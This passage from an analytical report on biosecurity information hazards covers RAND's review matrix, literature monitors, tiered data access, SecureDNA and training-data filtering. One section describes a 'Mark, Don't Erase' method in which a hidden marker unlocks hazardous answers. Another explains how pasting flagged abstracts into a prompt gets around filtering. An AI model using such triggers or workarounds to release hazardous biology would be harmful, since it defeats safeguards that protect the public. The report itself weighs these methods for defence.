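The leaders give the most weight to the risk group but also consider the written answers. Restricted sharing may be less secure than it sounds. One expert told RAND that it is very difficult to control information after giving it to the government, even on a need-to-know basis.

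RAND gives the example of a hypothetical study with a likelihood score of 3, roughly an even chance, and a consequence score of 2, one step above negligible. These scores put the study in the intermediate group, so RAND would do the research and publish the results but leave out the methods and any sensitive datasets.

The consequence score is harder to produce than the example suggests, because it depends on how well people could prevent, detect or trace misuse, and RAND concedes that judging this may be beyond the researchers' expertise. Researchers may answer "I don't know", and the leaders are supposed to examine those answers more closely.

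RAND's team also warned that matrices of this kind fail to distinguish between small probabilities. A likelihood score of 1 covers everything from almost impossible to "very unlikely," which extends up to 20 percent on the intelligence analysts' scale. In the team's example, a 0.01 percent chance and a 1 percent chance get the same score, although the second is 100 times the first.

Suppose a level 2 harm is a loss of 10 units and a catastrophe is a loss of 1 million. An even chance of the level 2 harm has an expected loss of 5. A 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe has an expected loss of 100, and a 1 percent chance has one of 10,000. All three could fall in the intermediate group and lead to the same advice. The team therefore recommended especially careful judgment for unlikely but severe events, possibly including direct calculations of expected loss. This is sensible, but many of the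 hardest decisions in biosecurity concern such events, so the matrix is least useful to the center for those decisions.

### Where a literature monitor fits

A literature monitor that only scores published papers falls under the last part of RAND's first question because it may amplify existing hazards by making them easier to find, though it doesn't discover a new type of hazard or create a new instance of one. RAND's researchers would therefore have to consider the monitor's output even if no single paper was alarming, and judge whether that output was serious enough to be "of concern", a threshold much like the one for DURC.

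Other review processes also mention aggregation, but a monitor would never reach the questions about it. The US government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024), written for the policy that the July 2026 rules replaced, told reviewers to consider whether research "consolidates information in novel ways" and whether the results would become dangerous when combined with other available knowledge. But the required review covered only certain kinds of experiments with specified pathogens and toxins.

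The University of Notre Dame's *Principal Investigator Self-Assessment of Category 1 and 2 Research Activities* turned this guidance into a form with checkboxes. One box was for results that someone could misuse in combination with similar, readily available research, and another was for work that "highlights or consolidates existing vulnerabilities". A scientist building a literature monitor would not have reached either box, because the form ended once they answered that the project involved no listed pathogens.

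*Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), helps research funders review proposals. Funders who use it should check that grantees have a plan for handling information hazards before publication. But its first question is whether the research takes place entirely on a computer. If so, funders must use other guidelines, because NTI is still developing its own for such work.

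RAND's process is therefore unusual in giving a monitor a route to review. But to apply the word "amplify," the researcher has to decide how much easier a danger must be to find before the answer is yes.

### Totals and a ranked list

Suppose a RAND team builds a monitor that scores 20,000 published abstracts and rates 240 of them as highly worrying. The team could report that 1.2 percent of the abstracts were rated highly worrying and give the monitor's error rates, or it could publish the 240 titles, ranked by score.

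The team should answer yes to the first question for the ranked list. It could reasonably answer no for the totals, since nobody can find a particular paper from a percentage. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) made a similar distinction in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*. They considered it safe to say that some companies selling synthetic DNA don't screen their orders adequately, but thought a list of those companies would be an information hazard.

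However, the team creates the same ranked file whichever version it publishes. Even if it publishes only totals, the file is still on RAND's computers and could leak. A researcher who thinks only about the published report would probably answer "no," but a careful one would answer "maybe" and explain how the team will protect the file.

If the researcher answers yes or maybe, the release plan clearly shows the center's leaders how the two versions differ, but the scores may not. The chance that somebody causes a catastrophe because of the ranked list is surely far below 20 percent, so the list gets a likelihood score of 1. The totals also get a 1, although the chance that they lead to a catastrophe may be thousands of times smaller. If the researcher enters a catastrophic consequence for both versions, they land in the same cell of the matrix.

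The researcher could instead score a more modest event, in which someone with bad intentions uses the list to find a paper they would otherwise have missed. This might have an even chance of happening and a fairly small consequence, so it would score 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence, as in RAND's example. Those scores correspond to a recommendation to publish without sensitive data, so the team would release the totals and withhold the list. For the totals alone, the same event would score 1 for likelihood. The process can therefore distinguish the version with the list from the version with only the totals, but only if the researcher chooses the right event to score.

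RAND could make its review more reliable by also asking how much the output would help a misuser who already has the separate papers. The totals would add almost nothing, while the ranked list would cut the reading from 20,000 abstracts to 240.

Even if somebody else will soon publish a similar list, the team could add risk by publishing first. Bakerlee and Alexanian made this point with a hypothetical new weapon design that makes up 5 percent of the catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years and will become widely known in ten. Publicizing it today increases the world's exposure from 20 years to 30, so the risk from it rises by half. The same reasoning applies to a list of public papers, though the list would do far less damage. If a similar list would appear within a month, publishing early would make little difference.

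Completing the forms again at the end is particularly useful for a monitor. A team might propose to publish totals and later decide to attach the scored dataset so other researchers can check its work. RAND's reviewers could catch this change before publication, while reviewers who saw only the proposal would miss it.

### Who checks the answers

RAND's process depends heavily on researchers assessing their own work. Biosecurity specialists are probably better at this than most biologists, but they also want to publish, and someone who has spent a year on a report may underestimate its risks.

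Experts can also disagree about how much published information helps an attacker, even in a past case. RAND's paper describes al-Qaeda's anthrax program as guided entirely by open literature, while Pita and Gunaratna's account gives more weight to what the group lacked. Someone who accepted RAND's description would probably give a detailed publication a higher likelihood score than someone who accepted Pita and Gunaratna's.

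The review board could correct such errors, but only if the center's leaders convene it. Even then it only advises, and *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* says that "all decisions remain internal to the Center". The leaders also have an interest in publishing work that funders and policymakers will notice. RAND's team acknowledged that self-regulation can fall short. Critics of the H5N1 decision made a similar complaint about NIH.

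Outsiders can't tell how well the process works. RAND's team reported trying the questions on RAND projects but did not report the results. It suggested that institutions keep internal logs and consider publishing anonymized cases or statistics, but did not require either. There appears to be no public record of how many projects the center has reviewed or restricted, or how often it has convened the board.

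The center could safely publish some of this. For instance, reporting that it had reviewed 40 projects and restricted six would not point anyone to a dangerous finding. It could also give ten researchers the same imaginary projects and publish how closely their scores agreed. If their scores for a project differed widely, RAND would know not to rely on one person's answers.

### Why a simple process may still be better

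The best argument for RAND's process is that researchers might use it. The first form usually takes less than 30 minutes and the second about an hour. Even if the final versions took as long, a team would spend about three hours on the forms over the whole project. The final versions should take less time, because researchers can copy answers that have not changed.

More elaborate systems have often reviewed very little. According to RAND's paper, few biosecurity projects went through federal review because it was slow and opaque. NSABB acknowledged that earlier policies had caught only a small fraction of the relevant research. The US government's 2024 guidance ran to more than 75 pages. It had to be longer than RAND's forms because it covered laboratory safety as well as information, but a busy researcher is much more likely to finish RAND's 26 questions than to read the whole guidance.

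Informal review has problems too. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes synthetic DNA, described one case at a National Academies workshop. Twist and Microsoft had drafted a report on a joint pilot project and asked reviewers about the risks of publishing it. The reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers can have too much influence, because authors tend to remove information until everyone is satisfied. Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary and a structured way to discuss these judgments. RAND's scores provide a simple version of this, since two reviewers who rate a likelihood at 2 and 4 can at least see what they disagree about.

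A simple process also makes it less likely that one person will publish something dangerous without consulting anyone. Bakerlee and Alexanian pointed out that even if 24 people discover a hazard and keep quiet, the 25th can release it irreversibly, and they advised people to consult others before acting. RAND's process requires researchers to submit their answers to someone else, which is useful even when the scores are poor.

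The scores are good enough to help the center's leaders decide which projects need more discussion, but not to be the only basis for deciding what to publish. The leaders should probably convene the review board for a project that produces a ranked list of dangerous research, even if the matrix rates the risk as low.

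## Tiered access and filtered training data

Under RAND's process, researchers should share high-risk results only with selected people who need them. If the results are a large dataset, somebody has to store it, check the people who ask for it and fund both for as long as the data is dangerous. Similarly, a company that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences needs a list of them, and an AI developer that wants to keep dangerous papers out of training data needs a way to recognize them. Each safeguard leaves somebody holding a list or archive that could itself help someone who wants to misuse it.

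### The IBBIS arrangement

On October 2, 2025, *Science* published a biosecurity screening study by researchers at Microsoft and several other organizations. The paper leaves out some of the data and code, which the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) holds and gives to researchers who qualify. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, this was the first time, to the company's knowledge, that a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

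Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want to do with the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the requests, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes nondisclosure terms. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said on a Microsoft podcast that most people who work at a recognizable institution and have a reason for asking should be able to get access. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why they were rejected, and they can reply if they think it made a mistake.

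The material comes in three tiers. The first contains data the study generated, the second adds the results of tests on that data, and the third includes the software. Alexanian thought that the data alone might make a misuser's life a bit easier, and that the data plus the results might make it "quite a bit easier". The second tier is more sensitive than the first because it combines the data with the results, much as a list of papers becomes more sensitive when someone adds a column of danger scores.

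The team decided what to withhold by asking whether making an item public would change the risk at all. This is close to the standard Lewis and colleagues proposed, and it also gave the team reasons to publish. Alexanian said the *Science* paper restored a lot of information the team had left out of its December 2024 preprint. The journal's peer reviewers had also asked for some of the withheld details.

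Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the program permanently. IBBIS can declassify the material if the risk subsides, and another trusted organization will take over if IBBIS can no longer do the job.

IBBIS provides what US officials lacked for the H5N1 papers in 2012, including a committee to vet requests and a contract for recipients to sign. It may also avoid part of the legal problem those officials faced, since freedom-of-information laws generally apply to governments, not private nonprofits. US export controls and other countries' disclosure laws could still create legal obstacles.

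The Microsoft team also had much more time. Bruce Wittmann, one of the researchers, said on the podcast that the screening companies fixed the problem within a week or two and that the team wrote the paper within a month. The team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish and how. A delay like that is acceptable when defenders already have the fix, but in 2012 many flu experts believed that surveillance depended on the details. Wittmann hopes other teams will be faster now that they have an example to follow.

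A journal can offer this arrangement to authors, but it can't force them to keep their material private. The National Academies noted that authors can release data, code and AI models at any time, on almost any platform.

### Checking orders against a secret list

SecureDNA is a free service that checks orders for synthetic DNA against a database of hazards. If the database were public, it would itself be an information hazard. In its description of the project, the MIT Media Lab argued that using a public database to block a newly discovered threat would give malicious people a blueprint and a reason to use it.

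SecureDNA therefore splits each order into short overlapping sequences, turns each one into a cryptographic fingerprint and looks for the same fingerprint in the database. With ordinary fingerprints, anyone could test guesses on their own computer, which is also the flaw in fingerprinting the titles of flagged preprints one by one. The developers' paper, *Safeguarding DNA synthesis*, explains that SecureDNA's fingerprints take several separate machines to compute. An attacker who breaks into only some of them can't read a customer's order, and SecureDNA never receives the customer's sequences.

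However, a customer who gets a match learns that a particular sequence is in the database. Someone with unlimited orders could slowly reconstruct part of the database, so SecureDNA also limits the number of queries. In the version that cryptographers analyzed in 2025, the servers did not verify who they were communicating with, and under some conditions an attacker with a corrupted server could have evaded those limits.

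A literature monitor could use a similar method to let others check papers against a secret list of flagged ones. The method would suit a journal editor checking a few papers, but not an AI developer removing every flagged paper from a training set. To find the flagged papers among the 52,713 preprints in the bioRxiv survey, the developer would have to check every one, and would then know the whole list. A limit of 1,000 checks a day would delay this by only 53 days. SecureDNA also relies on exact matches, which work much better for DNA sequences than for ideas that two papers express differently.

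### Biosecurity data levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposed restricting a small class of data that developers could use to train biological AI models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences and laboratory measurements. A related article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, called on governments and research funders to restrict a narrow set of pathogen data. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who helped write the proposal, said the concern was not about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT or Claude, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

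The proposal has five levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 provides managed access, with logs and download limits. Level 2 adds identity checks, level 3 requires approval for the intended use, and level 4 requires screening in advance. At levels 3 and 4, the data stays in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that researchers send their code to. They can take away only results that have passed a check.

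Some of these controls deal directly with aggregation. The system could watch for people who use unusual combinations of datasets, which a curator checking one submission at a time would miss. The rules could also depend partly on how much data an experiment collects. That would raise the problem in Smith's puzzle about missile silos, because two laboratories could each stay just below the limit and still produce the complete set between them.

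Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it. A committee would review their decisions by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to everyone, including privately funded scientists, whom most earlier US policies left out. The board would be separate from the agencies that fund research, which addresses a complaint critics made about NIH in the H5N1 case.

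The evidence for the proposal is promising but limited. Leaving viral data out of two biological models made them worse at tasks involving viruses. When some of the researchers who made the proposal retrained one of the models on the kind of data it had lacked, its predictions improved. The data matters, but researchers still have to find out which types matter most. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn dangerous skills from large amounts of less sensitive data.

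The proposal covers only newly created data. This is sensible, since nobody can take back what people have already downloaded, but it leaves out most of what a literature monitor reads. A ranked list of papers would probably fall under level 0, because it is not one of the types of biological data that the higher levels cover. If a monitor extracted measurements from thousands of old papers into one table, officials would have to decide whether the table was new data. A biological model could learn from the table much more easily than from the separate papers.

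Clear rules would also reveal to the public which data experts consider most dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues want rules specific enough that scientists don't have to argue about them, and avoiding those arguments is a good reason to accept this risk. A rule that describes a broad type of data reveals much less than a list of particular papers or datasets.

### Removing dangerous text

AI developers can also restrict what a language model learns by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this on models that anyone can download and modify. Such models need safeguards that are hard to undo, because a user can retrain the model or remove a separate filter.

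The researchers built a multi-stage filter that used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents and a classifier to examine them more closely. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, and tested their knowledge of subjects related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on these tests, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with existing safeguards added after the initial training.

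The filter's second stage is important because keywords alone can remove far too much. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) applied three keyword lists to a collection of coronavirus papers. The narrowest list removed 0.46 percent of the records, the middle one 20.87 percent and the broadest 70.40 percent. Keyword filtering would remove much less of ordinary web text, but it could remove a large part of the virology from the training data of a model for virologists.

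Filtering may be less durable for models trained on biological data. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering the training data of protein models was effective and selective, but the protection did not necessarily survive retraining. Restricting new data could make the protection last longer, since an attacker needs suitable data to retrain a model. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest developers could then release some models openly with less worry.

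A good filter also produces a collection of the documents it removed, which the developer has to delete or guard. Publishing the filter would reveal many of the same documents, just as publishing the full method of the bioRxiv survey reveals most of its list.

### Marking dangerous text instead

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, proposed keeping dangerous text and marking it. They further trained an existing model on text with a special marker before each sentence that scored above a hazard threshold. They then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. The company running the model never gives the public the marker, so the model normally refuses.

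In the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 tested, this reduced accuracy on a test of hazardous biology from 79.2 to 17.9 percent, while accuracy on more general questions fell only from 79.7 to 74.2 percent. Training the same model simply to refuse cut accuracy on the hazardous biology test to 1.9 percent, but general accuracy fell to 47.9 percent.

The 18 and 93 percent figures describe that model best, though the paper's abstract presents them as if they held for all five. Across the five, accuracy on hazardous questions after marking ranged from 17.4 to 30.2 percent, and two models kept only about 78 percent of their general score. Even the best model refused 33 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 97 after simple refusal training. The main comparison was with refusal training and methods that try to erase knowledge from a finished model, so it doesn't show whether marking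 works better than filtering the training data from the start.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a marked model still contains the dangerous knowledge, so marking depends on the company keeping the model on its own computers. In their tests, users who guessed the marker and typed it gained nothing, but the researchers did not try to protect against someone stealing the model. Filtering, by contrast, is meant for models that people can download.

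### A filtered model can still read

Filtering reduces what a model remembers, but O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example when a search tool supplied it.

A literature monitor works by giving a model papers to read. Even if a developer removed every flagged preprint from the training data, a user could paste the abstracts into a prompt and ask the model to compare them. The user would still have to find the preprints, but a leaked list of flagged papers would make that easy and could undo some of the benefit of filtering.

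Filtering would probably help more against coaching, since a model that has never learned a subject is less able to teach it. But if the user gives it a good textbook chapter along with the paper, it may recover some of that ability. More capable models will probably make better use of whatever they read.

Filtering could also make the monitor less accurate. In 24 training runs, Lee and colleagues found that models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing dangerous questions without refusing harmless ones. The correlation was moderate (0.54), and refusing questions is different from scoring papers. Still, the result suggests that a funder who wants accurate scores may need a model that retains hazardous knowledge. The funder would then have to protect both the model and its list.

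### Announcing a weakness without explaining it

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

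In Bostrom's terms, the companies released the idea and withheld the data, as the NSABB tried to do in 2011. Withholding the data is easier to justify in cryptography because defenders can act without the details. The statement urges everyone to move to newer cryptographic standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. A bank can follow this advice without knowing how the attacks work, but a laboratory watching for dangerous changes in H5N1 had to know what they were.

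Secrecy may not last long, however. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they note in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Announcing that there is something to find may also encourage others to look. The companies therefore protected their models as well as the written results, since someone with access to the same model might have been able to reproduce those results. They tightened security around the most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

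Anthropic had been more open in July, when the weaknesses it found affected no systems in use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explained how outsiders could check such work. For HAWK, a researcher can share code that anyone can run to confirm that it breaks a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours. The AES result is harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but human experts still have to make sure it proves the right statement.

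For the December findings, the public has to rely on the companies and on governments that have seen the evidence. IBBIS lets outside researchers apply for the data it holds, but the statement gives them no way to apply for the methods. Partial disclosure also left people unsure how serious the problem was. The government had referred to the discoveries on December 2, three days before the companies explained them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

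### The costs of holding the list

| Safeguard | Who holds the sensitive material | What other people can do |
|---|---|---|
| IBBIS arrangement | A nonprofit | Apply for access |
| SecureDNA | The operators of the service | Check an order without seeing the list |
| Biosecurity data levels (proposed) | Data providers and secure research environments | Use most data freely and apply for the rest |
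| Filtered training data | The developer, unless it deletes what it removed | Use a model that has not learned the material |
| Marked training data | The company running the model | Ask questions, most hazardous ones refused |
| December 2026 statement | Anthropic and OpenAI | Move to newer cryptography |

Restricting access favors people with time and good connections. In its *Request for Research Access* form, Biohub warns scientists who want to use restricted terms or sequences on its biology platform that approval may take up to 30 days. Bloomfield and colleagues cite complaints that NIH committees took months to decide on requests for genetic data and that some decisions seemed arbitrary. A well-funded laboratory can work on something else while it waits, but a student with one summer for a project may give up. IBBIS accepts applicants without a recognizable institution if they can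 explain why they don't have one, though these applicants will probably find it harder to convince a committee.

NTI recommends that access to AI tools for biology depend on each tool's risk, and that developers balance security against equitable access. Trusted research environments could make that balance harder to achieve because they are expensive to run, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund one that small laboratories can use. They also propose lifting the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. Somebody would have to decide this within days, when the data would be most useful and possibly also most dangerous.

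Restrictions also make mistakes harder to find. The people most motivated to find fault with a study may not get access. A researcher who signs a nondisclosure agreement can look for errors in the withheld data, but may be unable to publish the evidence. IBBIS could reduce this problem by letting approved critics publish their conclusions and error rates without the underlying data.

The third drawback is the risk that the material is stolen or leaked, which grows with the number of users. Suppose each approved user has a 0.5 percent chance per year of leaking it, by accident or on purpose. If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 10 percent with 20 users and about 63 percent with 200 (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Giving more people access makes the system fairer and improves outside checking, but it also makes a leak more likely.

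A trusted research environment eases this conflict because users never receive a copy, but it puts more material in one place. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, plans tiered access for a shared system called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. The same approach will protect human genomes, clinical records and companies' proprietary designs. Such a system would attract thieves who have no interest in biological weapons, and a serious breach could expose all of this data at once.

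Organizations could reduce the damage from a theft by storing the parts of a collection separately. If the test results make IBBIS's data more dangerous, one organization could hold the data and another the results. One office could keep a literature monitor's list of papers under random code numbers, and another could keep the scores. A thief would then need both files to find the highest-rated papers. Legitimate users would also need two approvals, which would make the delays worse.
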